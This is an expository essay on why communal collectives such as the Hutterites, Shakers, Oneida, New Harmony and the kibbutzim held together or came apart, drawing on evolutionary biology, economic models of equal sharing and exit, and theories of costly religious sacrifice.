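# Attempts to merge people into communal collectives, and why most came apart

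## What communal collectives tried to merge, and what makes a group one individual

A commune is a group of people, not all of them kin, who choose to live and work together and hold most of their property in common. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist church that arose in central Europe in the 1520s, have held goods in common for most of the time since, and now live in several hundred farming colonies in Canada and the United States. The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, built villages across the north-eastern United States from the 1780s. The Welsh manufacturer Robert Owen opened New Harmony, a secular commune in Indiana, in 1825, and the preacher John Humphrey Noyes founded the Oneida Community in New York State in 1848. In Palestine, Jewish settlers set up the first kibbutz in 1910. A kibbutz (plural kibbutzim) is an Israeli communal settlement founded on common property and equal sharing,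 which means that members receive the same amount, or what they need, regardless of how much they produce.

Communist states built collectives on some of the same principles but made membership compulsory. In forced collectivization, the state orders households to merge their farms into collective ones, and they have no real right to refuse. The Chinese government introduced people's communes across the countryside in 1958. These went further than most such schemes and, despite their name, are not communes as defined here.

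Few of these collectives kept their original form. They all struggled with member interests, meaning what members want for themselves, their partners and their children, as distinct from what the group wants. Founders usually hoped that a shared life would close that gap, but they varied a good deal in how much of life they tried to share.

### Seven things a group can merge

"Common property" covers several arrangements that a group can adopt one at a time. Households can pool land and tools and still divide the harvest. They can pool income and still cook at home, or share consumption too, with a common dining hall and clothing store. A group can also assign work, set the rules of marriage and raise children collectively. Merging decisions only means that one body decides for everyone, and that body may be an assembly of equals or a single prophet. The table shows each group at its most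 communal stage.

| Group | Land and tools | Income | Consumption | Work | Marriage | Child-rearing | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Harmony | Owen's land, in common use | Pooled in principle from 1826 | Community store, some common meals | Assigned by department | Left to couples | Boarding school | Assembly, with Owen dominant |
| Shakers | Common | Pooled, no wages | Common | Assigned | Abolished | Apart from parents | Elders and eldresses |
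| Oneida | Common | Pooled, no wages | Common | Assigned, often rotated | All adults married to all | Children's house | Noyes and senior members |
| Hutterites | Common | Pooled, small allowance | Common kitchen, family dwellings | Elected posts and rotas | Left to couples | Kindergarten by day, family at night | Vote of baptised men |
| Classic kibbutz | Common, on leased national land | Pooled, equal sharing | Common dining hall and laundry | Assigned, partly rotated | Left to couples | Children's house, usually overnight | General assembly |
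| Chinese people's commune | Common | Work points and free grain | Mess halls | Assigned by team leaders | Left to couples | Nurseries, mostly by day | Party officials |

These groups differed most on marriage. The Shakers prevented private couples by abolishing marriage, and Oneida did so by extending it to the whole community. The other four groups left couples alone.

The table also makes the mergers look more complete than they were. According to the Manitoba Historical Society's *The Hutterites*, no Hutterite home has a kitchen and women take turns in the communal kitchen, bakery and garden, but families spend the rest of the day together after a short evening service. *Personal Property Among Hutterites*, a study of modernising colonies, describes members acquiring private possessions, to some degree, in almost all colonies. The Hutterites, the most durable communal tradition in the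 table, have therefore long been only partly merged.

### The collective action problem

Suppose a hundred members share equally everything they produce. One of them works an extra hour and adds twenty dollars' worth of grain to the store. That member gets twenty cents of this, and the others get the remaining $19.80. Most people would rather have the hour off. But if all hundred take it off, they all end up poorer than if they had all worked. In a collective action problem like this one, each person does better by holding back, whatever the others do, although all would do better if nobody held back. Free riding is taking a full share of what a group produces while contributing less than one's part.

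This has little to do with laziness, since even a member who would gladly work alongside willing neighbours may slacken after a season of watching others rest. Enforcement has the same problem, because the person who confronts an idler bears all the unpleasantness of the quarrel and gets a hundredth of the benefit. Economists have modelled how effort and membership respond to equal sharing, but the arithmetic above is enough to show why people need some reason besides their share to keep working.

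Many founders thought this something would be a weaker sense of self. The psychological evidence gives some reason to doubt it. Ainsworth, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) reviewed research on group performance and found that groups did better when members remained distinct people with distinct roles, because others could then hold each of them accountable. They also found that blending individuals into the group lowered the quality of its work. These findings concern groups in general, and communes of believers may differ. Still, they suggest that a group can pool property without blurring its members together, and that blurring them may worsen the free riding that pooling invites. Hutterite colonies pool property but keep roles distinct. Each has a named head cook, head seamstress and head gardener, and members know who is responsible for each job.

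### How separate organisms became one

Mergers of this kind have succeeded elsewhere in nature. In an evolutionary transition in individuality, once independent units come to live, reproduce and be selected as one larger individual. Single cells became animals in this way, and solitary insects became ant and bee colonies. Wilmsen and Kost (2026) write in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* that after a completed transition, the former individuals can replicate only as part of the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each of them. Bourke (2023) adds in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that the parts must depend on one another, act together towards common reproductive goals, and have little conflict left between them.

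*Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard account of how the cells of a body, such as a human's, form one individual. The body grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells carry the same genes, apart from rare mutations. A gene that makes its carrier give up offspring to help another can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that the recipient carries the same gene by descent. Between full siblings *r* is one half, so the recipient must gain more than twice what the helper forgoes. Between two cells of one body *r* is 1, so the recipient need only gain more than the helper forgoes. This is why a skin cell can give up all prospect of descendants. Between strangers *r* is roughly zero, so relatedness cannot make such a gene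 spread, however large the benefit.

Two further features keep the arrangement stable. First, every generation passes through a single cell, so a mutant cell that doesn't cooperate can at best produce a body made up entirely of uncooperative cells, which fares badly against other bodies. Second, in many animals the cells that will become eggs and sperm separate early from the rest, so a mutation in the liver or skin dies with the animal. Differences in reproductive success among a body's cells therefore have almost no effect in the long run. In cancer, the most familiar exception, a line of cells multiplies at the body's expense and cooperation breaks down, but Howe and colleagues point out that such a line normally dies with its host.

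The account does not fit every case. Many flatworms, sea stars and other animals reproduce by splitting or budding and go for long periods without a single-cell stage, and Howe and colleagues argue that theorists have overstated how free of conflict bodies must be. But the same review describes a case that suggests how hard it is to assemble an individual from separate members. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms a multicellular body when separate amoebae crawl together. Their average relatedness in the wild is 0.98, far above that of any human family. Some lineages nevertheless get more than their share of places among the spores, leaving others to form the sterile stalk, and the species has never become permanently multicellular.

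Insect colonies are closer to the human case, because they are families whose members' interests do not fully coincide. In many ants, bees and wasps, a worker can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and other workers prevent it. Biologists call this worker policing, and Bourke considers it one of the main ways a colony is held together. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma gives conflict a much smaller role. He argues that the transition began only where a founding pair mated for life. A worker was then as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring, so at the outset there was nothing to police. Bourke accepts this for bodies but disputes it for insects, where a daughter might gain by replacing the founding queen. For communes, the dispute matters less than the shared premise that these transitions started among close kin.

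Colonies that have gone through the transition can still be divided over distribution. Their members forage together with little friction but disagree over which brood to feed. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* gives a theoretical argument that conflict over one trait can pull other, uncontested traits away from their best values, so the conflict over brood could affect foraging too. Similarly, a dispute over shares in a commune can spoil the harvest, though the mechanism there would be resentment rather than genetics.

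Unrelated organisms can also merge into one individual. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) distinguishes fraternal transitions, which unite relatives, from egalitarian ones, which unite unrelated partners, as when one microbe began living inside another and gave rise to the complex cell. Unrelated partners must align their reproductive interests and pass to the next generation together, conditions that relatives largely meet already. A commune of unrelated adults who may leave and take their children with them meets neither condition.

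### Whether human groups come near it

Biologists and social scientists disagree about whether any human society has gone through such a change. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) argues that humanity is in the middle of one. As evidence, it cites the growth of the largest political units from hundreds of people to more than a billion, the increase in occupations from a handful to thousands, and the fact that hardly anyone could now survive apart from society. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) replies that dependence is not enough, because selection can build a new individual only if groups reproduce in numbers, and human societies mostly grow or persist without producing daughter societies. This reply is persuasive about nations and empires. *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (ProSocial World, 2022) takes an intermediate position, arguing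 that early humans suppressed differences in success within the band by ganging up on bullies, and so became "crude superorganisms", though far less integrated than a beehive.

Communes are a more interesting test than nations because some of them reproduced as groups or controlled their members' reproduction. When a Hutterite colony reaches roughly 120 to 150 people, it buys land, builds a second site, divides into two equal groups and draws lots to decide which one moves, so that no family can secure the better place for itself. The online encyclopedia Peaceful Societies attributes the timing to members' interests, because in a mature colony most men over thirty hold the important posts for life, younger men have no way to advance, and rivalry grows until the colony divides. The colony does reproduce as a group, but this is only half of the transition to being one individual, since each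 couple still has its own children.

The Shakers forbade sex, which removed all differences in reproductive success among members, more completely than any insect colony does. But they had no equivalent of a queen or of egg cells, so they depended on converts and on children born to others. Oneida came closest to both removing those differences and producing its own next generation when, from 1869, a committee decided which members should have children together.

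### Kesebir's five conditions

A looser standard may suit human groups better. The psychologist Selin Kesebir asks when a group of people behaves like a superorganism, the biologists' word for a colony so integrated that it acts as one organism. Kesebir (2011), in *The Superorganism Account of Human Sociality*, lists five conditions:

1. means of integrating the individual units, chiefly communication;
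2. means of achieving unity of action;
3. little heritable variation within the group;
4. a common fate;
5. means of resolving conflicts of interest in the collective's favour.

Founders can do a lot to promote communication through rules, such as requiring daily meetings, common meals and worship. The Shakers took their name from their ecstatic worship and later danced in formation. *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (Kesebir, 2019) counts moving in unison among the ways people come to feel part of something larger, though its evidence is largely the testimony of observers and of old soldiers recalling drill. Rules can also provide for settling conflicts. Disapproval and exclusion are easy to impose, and people fear both. Oneida had members sit through sessions in which other members criticized them, and The Western Producer's *Assigned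 roles give members sense of purpose* reports that a Hutterite congregation can remove an office-holder who does badly.

Unity of action is harder to legislate. A constitution can create a leader or an assembly, but on Kesebir's account people defer willingly to those they regard as one of themselves, and a constitution can't produce that feeling. Common fate is also hard to legislate. Equal sharing evens out incomes, and monogamy and shared food even out the chances of raising children, but a member who can leave and earn more elsewhere shares the group's fate only provisionally.

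No rule can make a commune's members share genes. Even among the Hutterites, who marry almost entirely within their church, parents are more closely related to their own children than to their neighbors' children. Kesebir proposes culture as a substitute, since people who learn the same norms come to behave alike. Kesebir cites an experiment in which psychology students went along with a wrong answer 58 percent of the time when it came from other psychology students and 8 percent when it came from students of ancient history. The effect is strong, but it depends on whom a person identifies with, which can change within a lifetime. Each generation born in a commune also has to learn the norms, from parents who may be less certain of them than the founders were.

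Kesebir finds that outside threats, which founders do not control, activate all these mechanisms, and that peace and plenty weaken them. President George W. Bush's approval rating, for example, rose from 51 to 90 percent in September 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Persecuted sects and kibbutzim on a contested frontier also faced outside threats. If Kesebir is right, members' separate interests should return when a commune prospers in safety, even if its rules stay the same.

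### Forms of decay

"Failure" is too coarse a word for what happens then. A collective can decay in at least five ways, which often overlap:

- Dissolution is the plainest: the members divide or abandon the property and go their own ways. New Harmony did so in 1827, after about two years.
- In conversion, members exchange their common ownership for shares in a company and start to draw wages. Oneida became a joint-stock company in 1881 and went on to prosper as a maker of silverware.
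- Loss of members can hollow out a group whose rules stay intact, especially when the young and the skilled are the ones who leave, as many did from the kibbutzim.
- Ageing without recruits needs no departures at all. The Shakers never voted to disband, and a handful remain at one village in Maine.
- Sometimes the shell survives the sharing. People keep the name, the site and the neighbours but return to private income, as most kibbutzim eventually did.

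Estimates of how long communes last depend on what counts as an end. A researcher who records only dissolutions will class the last Shakers as a success, while one who asks whether members still share will date the end of many kibbutzim to the year sharing stopped, even though the members stayed. A commune can also resume sharing after giving it up. According to *Renewal*, a history on a Hutterite website, the Hutterites gave up community of goods for the second time in 1819 but stayed in and around the same settlement in the Russian Empire, sharing some of the buildings and land. Forty years later, a group of them returned to community of goods.

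## Models of effort, exit and sacrifice in groups that share everything

The collective action problem gets worse as a group grows. If *n* members share equally, extra work worth 100 brings the worker 100/*n*, which is 0.25 in a kibbutz of 400, roughly the average size. Suppose the tiredness and lost leisure are as bad for the worker as losing 30. A member who cares only about their own return will do the work in a group of three, where it brings them 33, but not in a group of four, where it brings them 25. The work would give either group a net gain of 70.

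### How hard members work

Members also choose how hard to work. Suppose *e* units of effort produce 10*e* of output and *e*²/2 of tiredness, so each unit is more tiring than the last. A farmer working alone stops at 10 units, because any more would add more tiredness than output. She produces 100, and subtracting 50 for tiredness leaves her 50 better off. If ten such farmers share their output equally, each keeps only a tenth of what she adds, so each stops at one unit. Output per head drops from 100 to 10, and each farmer is 9.5 better off instead of 50.

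The kibbutzim did not fit this calculation, although most had several hundred members. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007), an economic study of why kibbutzim shared equally and then stopped, reports that observers put their standard of living above the Israeli average. The calculation must therefore leave something out, and economists usually point to monitoring, shame and repeated dealings.

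Monitoring lets a group penalise shirking. In a group of twenty that shares equally, a job that produces 100 and takes effort worth 30 returns 5 to the worker, who loses 25 by doing it. If neighbours notice half of all shirking, a penalty worth 50 offsets that loss, because the expected penalty is 25. A firm could deduct the penalty from wages, but a commune with equal sharing has no wages to cut. Someone also has to do the watching and punishing.

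Shaming people takes little effort. Kibbutz members worked, ate and brought up children among the same people, with little privacy and a lot of gossip. Abramitzky repeats a veteran's story from Degania, the first kibbutz, about a man who shirked. Nobody reproached him, but the mood around him in the dining hall that evening was so bad that he left the next morning. Members also used esteem as a reward. They promoted people they valued to leadership posts, and rotated the posts every few years so that others could have a turn.

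The Degania story also shows the limit of such pressure. When members are free to leave, a group cannot impose a penalty worse than leaving, because they can leave to avoid it. A commune whose members would lose little by leaving therefore has little influence over how hard they work.

Members have more reason to work when shirking would lose them later shares of the output. Suppose the twenty do the same job every season, and all stop working for good if one shirks. While everybody works, each gets 100 for effort valued at 30, a net gain of 70. A shirker gets 95 in the first season, since nineteen people's output is split twenty ways, and nothing after that. Shirking gains a member 25 once and loses them 70 in every later season, so they will work if each season matters to them at least 26 percent as much as the one before. With four hundred members, the threshold rises only to 30 percent.

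On this reasoning, size hardly matters as long as everyone can see who works and believes the threat. Both conditions are doubtful in a large group. Four hundred people are unlikely to abandon a harvest because one of them didn't work, and they may not know who it was. Abramitzky nevertheless found no link between a kibbutz's size and how equally it shared. The argument also has a weakness in groups of any size, because a member who plans to leave after the harvest has no later seasons to lose.

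### Who leaves

The departure of the most productive members, who could earn more outside, is known as brain drain. A member stays if

average product + value of insurance and forfeited wealth ≥ outside wage.

The average product is what each member receives under equal sharing. Insurance guarantees members a full share when they are sick or unlucky. Lock-in is anything a member loses by leaving, including forfeited wealth.

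In a hypothetical commune, five members could earn 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 outside, and each produces that same amount for the commune. At first, insurance and the wealth they would forfeit by leaving make staying worth an extra 45. Then a financial crisis cuts the extra to 25.

| Stage | Members, by outside wage | Average product | Value of staying | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 | 100 | 145 | Nobody |
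| After the crisis | 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 | 100 | 125 | The 140 earner |
| After one departure | 60, 80, 100, 120 | 90 | 115 | The 120 earner |
| After two departures | 60, 80, 100 | 80 | 105 | Nobody |

The 120 earner leaves only because the 140 earner's exit lowered the average. Before that exit, staying was still worth 125 to the 120 earner, even after the crisis. How many members leave depends on the size of the extra. At 35, only the top earner goes. Below 20, the 100 earner follows the first two, and below 10 the 80 earner does as well, leaving one member.

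The commune could prevent the departures by paying members slightly unequally. If it pays the 140 earner 115, the extra 25 brings that member's total to 140, leaving no reason to leave. The other four split the remaining 385 and get about 96 each, which is enough to keep the 120 earner too. The lowest earner also gets 96, instead of the 80 left under strict equality after the departures. This assumes that unequal pay causes no resentment and doesn't weaken the insurance.

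Newcomers can set off the same process without any crisis. Equal sharing tends to attract applicants who expect to take out more than they put in, which is called adverse selection. Suppose that before the crisis the five admit a sixth person, who produces 40. The average falls from 100 to 90, so staying is worth 135 and the 140 earner leaves. A commune that shares equally has good reason to choose its members carefully.

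### Equal sharing as insurance

Abramitzky argues that people able to earn 140 joined because they did not yet know what they would be able to earn. The founders of kibbutzim were mostly young, unattached and similar in training. Any of them might turn out to be gifted or might fall ill, so equal sharing insured them against low earnings. In the early years, malaria could keep as much as half the workforce from working on a given day.

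The model has two periods. In the first, identical people each hand over wealth *K*, which they cannot take back, and agree on a rule for sharing. In the second, half of them turn out to have high productivity and could earn *θ*<sub>H</sub>, and half turn out to have low productivity and could earn *θ*<sub>L</sub>. Anyone may now leave, taking their earning power but not their *K*. The commune chooses what to give each type, *c*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>L</sub>, so as to maximise the members' expected satisfaction:

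½*u*(*c*<sub>H</sub>) + ½*u*(*c*<sub>L</sub>).

The function *u* rises more slowly the more a person has, so people dislike risk. The commune cannot hand out more than its members' earnings plus their wealth, and it must give each type of member at least as much as they could earn outside.

Without the second limit, the best rule would always be equal sharing. With it, equal sharing keeps everyone only if

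*K* ≥ (*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *θ*<sub>L</sub>)/2.

If the two types can earn 140 and 60 elsewhere, an equal split will keep the able only if each person has put in a *K* of at least 40. With a *K* of 50, everyone receives 150, which is more than the able could earn elsewhere. With a *K* of 25, an equal split would give everyone 125 and the able would leave. The best the commune can do then is pay them 140 and the others 110.

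Joining is still worthwhile at that point. Someone who stayed out and kept the 25 would end up with 165 or 85, depending on luck, while a member would end up with 140 or 110. Both average 125, but membership narrows the gap between good and bad luck from 80 to 30.

A commune that insists on equality when *K* is 25 loses its able members, who leave with 140. The members who stay receive the forfeited wealth and again get 110 each. In Abramitzky's model, strict equality with departures therefore leaves everyone as well off as unequal pay without departures. In the five-member example, departures hurt those who stayed because the extra value disappeared when a member left instead of passing to the others. Real communes have both kinds of value. Land and machinery remain for others to use, but a member's enjoyment of the company ends when that member leaves.

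The model accounts for several kibbutz rules that seem to come purely from socialist conviction. Whatever the founders intended, these rules either made members give up more if they left or kept out people who were likely to be a burden. Members did not own their homes, could not sell the things they used and could not accept gifts from outside. The bylaws forbade dividing the common property among members even if the kibbutz dissolved. Kibbutzim spent heavily on swimming pools, tennis courts and cultural centres, which members could enjoy only by staying. They admitted few outsiders who already knew their own prospects, and until the 1970s took in groups from youth movements and the army, whose members were young and much alike.

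Abramitzky's model predicts that the wealthiest kibbutzim would keep equality longest and that the most productive members would leave first. Sociologists had mostly explained this equality by ideology, which implies that the most committed kibbutzim would keep it longest. Both wealth and ideology mattered in the kibbutz data, but wealth explained more.

The model omits effort, on the assumption that social pressure keeps members working. Lock-in can help with effort, since members with more to lose have more reason to fear expulsion, but it can also keep people who have stopped caring about the community. The model also applies only where members are free to leave. Abramitzky points out that Soviet collective farms did not have to match what their members could get elsewhere.

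### Why a group might demand useless sacrifices

Some groups also demand sacrifices that produce nothing anyone can use, unlike surrendered property, which goes into the common store. Hutterites, for example, may not dance, gamble, wear jewellery or own musical instruments.

In *Sacrifice and stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) argued that strict rules on matters such as dress and visits to taverns can leave rational members better off. He treats religion as a club good, something people produce together and enjoy only as members. Each member's enjoyment depends on how fully the others take part, as it does in a choir, so half-hearted members spoil it for the rest. A group that could measure commitment would charge these members or expel them. Commitment is hard to measure, but the group can easily see whether someone wears the prescribed clothes or goes to the tavern.

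A small example shows how a ban can help. A commune has five committed members, whose work is worth 100 each, and five casual members, whose work is worth 20 each, so an equal share is 60. The outside world offers only evenings in a nearby town, worth 18 each to anyone. Committed members go to town once a week and casual members go five times. Adding these evenings to the equal share gives a committed member 78 and a casual member 150.

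Then the commune forbids trips to town. A casual member now gets 60 by staying and 90 by leaving, so the casual members start to leave. Each departure raises the share of those who remain, but even the last casual member would get only 87 by staying. The five committed members end up with 100 each, which leaves them 22 better off even though they have lost an evening they enjoyed. The ban only drives out every casual member if evenings in town are worth enough to them. If an evening were worth only 16, leaving would bring 80 for five evenings, and one casual member would do better to stay and live off the others.

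The ban also changes how the remaining members spend their time. A member who spends an evening in the commune's workshop gets only a fifth of the value of that work, so a trip to town was more attractive. Now that members can't go to town, they must choose between the workshop and sitting at home. Some will pick the workshop, even though they still get only a fifth of what they make. Odd clothes and haircuts can have a similar effect, because outsiders spend less time with people they find strange. Iannaccone extends the argument from churches to communes, fraternities, political parties and families.

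Members rarely explain their rules this way. In an account of their laboratory work, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues acknowledge that insiders speak of old traditions or hidden truths, while critics suspect indoctrination, coercion or irrationality. Others think strict groups simply attract people with unusual tastes. Studies of real communes have trouble ruling out these explanations, so these economists ran experiments with groups that had no ideology.

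Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, argues that the model explains very strict groups well but is less satisfactory for groups that require moderate sacrifice. Many religious groups are like this.

### Sacrifice as a signal

The anthropologist William Irons explained the same rules as a way for people to show commitment through costly signals, which are behaviours that an uncommitted person would find too burdensome to imitate. In his account, fasting, daily prayer and painful initiations are costly signals that allow members of a religious group to trust one another and so cooperate.

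The theory does not make clear how people could use fasting to tell believers from unbelievers. While living among the Yomut Turkmen of northern Iran, Irons reflected that anyone who wanted to settle there would do best to convert to Islam and practise it conspicuously. An unbeliever could do that too. Fasting would make both equally hungry, and both would get the benefits of membership.

Sosis (2003), in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?*, argues that believers and unbelievers see the sacrifices of ritual differently. Keeping a fast seems a much smaller sacrifice to someone who expects damnation for breaking it than to someone who doesn't. Performing a ritual also tends to produce the belief that makes it bearable. Psychologists have found that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done, and that they value a group more after a painful initiation. Ritual changes belief most readily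 in people whose beliefs are vague or already close to the group's. Firm unbelievers can perform rituals for years without coming to believe, as many Jews did after Christian rulers forced them to convert.

Sosis turns this into two conditions. Let *B*<sub>r</sub> be the benefit of belonging to a group of believers and *B*<sub>s</sub> the benefit of belonging to a group of sceptics, which is lower because sceptics have to spend more on watching and punishing each other. A ritual keeps free riders out, and keeps believers in, when

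cost as believers see it < *B*<sub>r</sub> − *B*<sub>s</sub> < cost as sceptics see it.

If the two benefits are 100 and 60, the difference is 40. Suppose each required fast is a burden of 10 to a believer and 25 to a sceptic. If the group requires one fast a year, a sceptic joins, because the burden of 25 is less than 40. Two fasts are a burden of 50 to the sceptic, who stays away, but only 20 to the believer, who joins. Three fasts also keep sceptics out and believers in, but five are a burden of 50 to the believer, who leaves. The lowest number that works depends on how burdensome sceptics find each fast, so a group may have to require more fasts than its believers would need.

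Sosis also offers a reason for private rituals, such as prayers said alone, which nobody can enforce. People who pray alone can't suspect themselves of doing it for show, as they might in company, so they convince themselves that they believe. That belief keeps the public rituals from feeling like much of a burden.

Few outsiders try to join Hutterite colonies under false pretences, so the sceptics who matter most there are members whose faith is fading. Sosis suggests that demanding requirements push these members to recommit or leave. Groups should therefore become stricter as outside life becomes more tempting, and they should lose many converts, who remember what they have given up, but few people born into the group. Sosis points to the Hutterites, nearly all of them born in the colonies, who lose only about 2 percent of their members. But Hutterite children finish their formal English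 schooling at eighth grade, which leaves them unqualified for most outside jobs. The exit condition would predict the same loyalty from their low outside wages alone, without signalling.

### Sacrifice as persuasion

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich shifts attention from fellow members to people who are still making up their minds in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* (2007). Language lets anyone profess a belief in order to exploit those who adopt it. Henrich proposes that people evolved to protect themselves by giving more weight to a professed belief when the speaker acts in a way that would be personally harmful if the belief were false. For example, a man who says blue mushrooms are delicious is more convincing after he has eaten one.

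Experiments with children fit this idea. In one, 25 percent of the children tried an unfamiliar food when a visitor set it out and called it something to eat, and 75 percent tried it when she also ate some. In other experiments, children watched an adult play a bowling game and then decide whether to give some of the winnings to charity. Children gave more after seeing the adult give, but hearing the adult recommend generosity had little or no effect. These studies support the claim about learning, but trying a snack or giving away tokens is a much smaller commitment than lifelong celibacy.

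Henrich's model follows two fractions of a population: *φ*, the share who hold a belief, and *q*, the share who perform a costly practice that goes with it. The practice spreads when

*φ* > *c*/*b*,

where *c* is its cost and *b* is its attraction for believers. The belief spreads when

*q* > 1/[1 + (*ψ*/*δ*)(1 − *c*)].

*ψ* measures how much more convincing believers become when they perform the practice, and *δ* how much more convincing unbelievers become when they abstain. If *c* is 0.2, *b* is 0.5 and *ψ* is three times *δ*, the practice spreads when more than 40 percent of people believe, and the belief spreads when more than about 29 percent perform the practice. Everyone ends up believing and performing if both shares start above these thresholds, while belief and practice die out if both start below them. If *ψ* and *δ* are both zero, so that people's actions don't make them more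 convincing, the practice always disappears.

In a commune, this would cause lapses to spread. When a few respected members stop making sacrifices, the young find the creed less believable, and as belief weakens, more people stop. In Henrich's account, a costly practice can also persist even if it does the group no good, because the practice makes the belief credible and the belief motivates the practice. Competition between groups then favours those whose practices happen to support cooperation.

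Henrich's equations describe a single population that isn't divided into groups. A later computer simulation applied similar learning rules to 300 simulated people who could join or leave groups that required sacrifices. Each run began with 20 groups and lasted 5,000 rounds. In every round, each person met someone and became more or less inclined to join or quit a group, depending partly on whether the other person acted in line with their professed beliefs. Groups that fell below a minimum size dissolved, and those that grew too large split.

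Across 100 runs of the simulation, the groups' total membership settled at fairly steady levels. Surviving groups had more consistent leaders than groups that died out in every run, and the difference was statistically significant in 87 percent of runs. Surviving groups also demanded greater sacrifices from members in 94 percent of runs, significantly so in 60 percent. Charisma differed significantly between the two in only 8 percent of runs. When the simulation included hostile outsiders, membership was on average 48 percent higher and varied about half as much.

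Some of these results follow directly from the simulation's assumptions. Its formulas made consistent members of high-cost groups more persuasive, and made every meeting with an enemy push people towards joining. The more informative results are that leaders' consistency mattered much more than their charisma, and that enemies made membership steadier as well as larger. The simulated groups produced and shared nothing, so the simulation is relevant to recruitment and loyalty but not to whether people in a commune do the work.

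### Telling the explanations apart

Under all of these accounts, demanding groups should often outlast easygoing ones, so finding that they do is not enough to choose between the accounts, which differ on narrower points.

| Explanation | What a costly requirement does | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Club goods | Drives out casual members and closes off other uses of time | Banning outside pleasures raises contributions even among strangers with no shared beliefs |
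| Signalling | Shows members whom to trust | Members trust those who bear the cost, are wary of converts and keep up rituals that nobody sees |
| Persuasion | Convinces onlookers, especially the young | Sacrifices by admired people spread belief, and useless practices can last |
| Simulation of costly groups | Makes consistent members better recruiters | A leader's consistency matters more than charisma, and enemies steady membership |

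A painful initiation that leaves a hidden scar would separate the first two accounts. It closes off no outside pleasure, so it should do little to redirect anyone's time, but it could still show the other initiates that the newcomer is serious. A ban on visits to town could redirect members' time, but it would signal nothing if they never learned whether the others obeyed. To test Henrich's account, a researcher would examine whether the beliefs of a commune's children follow what the adults say or what the adults give up.

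### When the price is too high

All these sacrifices also make membership less attractive, so the exit condition applies again. In the five-member commune before the crisis, staying was worth 145 to everyone. If a new requirement lowers that by 10, to 135, the 140 earner leaves. To prevent this, the requirement must also raise output by at least 5 per head, by removing idlers or getting the others to work harder. A commune with few idlers has little to gain from such a requirement.

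A requirement that once worked can also become too demanding when circumstances change. In the fasting example, believers accept two fasts, a burden of 20, because membership gives them 40 more than they could get elsewhere. If prosperity outside cuts that advantage to 15, the believers leave too, even though their faith has not weakened. Sosis cites research by the economist John Murray that fits this pattern, showing that Shaker numbers grew during recessions and shrank in good times. A group in this position may let in free riders if it relaxes its rules and drive out believers if it tightens them.

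A commune may also lose the members it needs. Iannaccone's casual members contributed little and had much to enjoy outside, so the ban removed people the others could easily spare. But skilled, hard-working members also have much to gain outside, and strict requirements can drive them out too, because they sort people by how much they would give up rather than by how much they contribute. Murray found that literate veteran Shakers became more likely to leave as new recruits raised the group's illiteracy rate, and that those who left included skilled craftspeople, capable managers and able leaders.

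## How particular communes ended or survived

### New Harmony's open door

In January 1825 Robert Owen bought New Harmony, a finished town with farms, mills and workshops, from the Harmony Society, a celibate German religious commune led by George Rapp. During Rapp's ten years there, the historian Donald Pitzer writes in the magazine *Communities* (1985), the Harmonists traded with twenty-two states and ten foreign countries. They then moved to Pennsylvania, where their society lasted into the twentieth century. Owen's followers, who had the same land and buildings, broke up in 1827.

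Rapp's people had followed him from Germany for the sake of their faith. Owen invited almost anyone who was industrious and well disposed, and eight or nine hundred people arrived within months, more than the town could comfortably house. He then went back to Britain for the rest of the year. Some newcomers were serious reformers, some were curious, and some wanted free board. Equal shares and open admission are enough to cause adverse selection, and Owen offered both. Several of the Harmonists' workshops stood idle because nobody in town knew the trade.

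Members of New Harmony at first earned credit at the community store for their work. In February 1826 they adopted full equality, and within weeks, unable to run the place themselves, they asked Owen to run it for a year. Two groups set up separate communities on the estate, one of them made up largely of religious farmers who disliked Owen's attacks on religion. Those who stayed quarrelled over who was working and who was only talking, and over the property, which Owen still owned. By the spring of 1827 he was leasing and selling plots to individuals, and he lost most of his fortune. No war, depression or hostile neighbour caused the breakup, and Owen's money probably delayed it.

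Participants disagreed about why New Harmony failed. Owen's son, Robert Dale Owen, blamed the recruits. Josiah Warren, a member who became a prominent American individualist, blamed the merger itself and concluded that people get along only when each controls their own time and property. Warren's explanation doesn't easily account for the Harmonists, who had merged their property just as fully in the same houses. Bad luck alone doesn't explain the failure either, since Pitzer reports that all sixteen communities inspired by Owen gave up sharing within two and a half years of New Harmony's founding.

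### Oneida's young people and its debts

John Humphrey Noyes's Oneida community picked its members for skill, property and conviction, and it lasted more than thirty years. All adults were married to one another, an arrangement the community called complex marriage, and members broke up couples who became too attached. They also used sessions of mutual criticism to discipline one another. When the programme of planned births began in 1869, fifty-three young women signed a pledge that they belonged first to God and second to Noyes, and thirty-eight young men signed a similar one. They had fifty-eight children over the next ten years.

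By then a generation had grown up inside the commune. Coffee (2019), in *The Oneida Community and the utility of liberal capitalism*, reports that about a quarter of the community in the 1870s was under twenty-one. These members worked but had no say in decisions, and their elders supervised their love affairs. The community also sent some of its young men to Yale, where they picked up worldly ideas. One founder's son, Charles Burt, became convinced that the community's habits and government needed reform. Many of the young wanted a husband or wife of their own. Noyes's sister Harriet Skinner complained that the boys especially were in "the most awful state of disrespect", and the leaders set up an Order of Obedience and Faithfulness to discipline them.

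At the same time, John Mears, a Presbyterian minister and college professor, led a campaign against the community's sexual practices, and the New York newspapers took up his campaign. Noyes fled to Canada in 1879 because he feared arrest. From there he advised his followers to give up complex marriage, and they did so that August.

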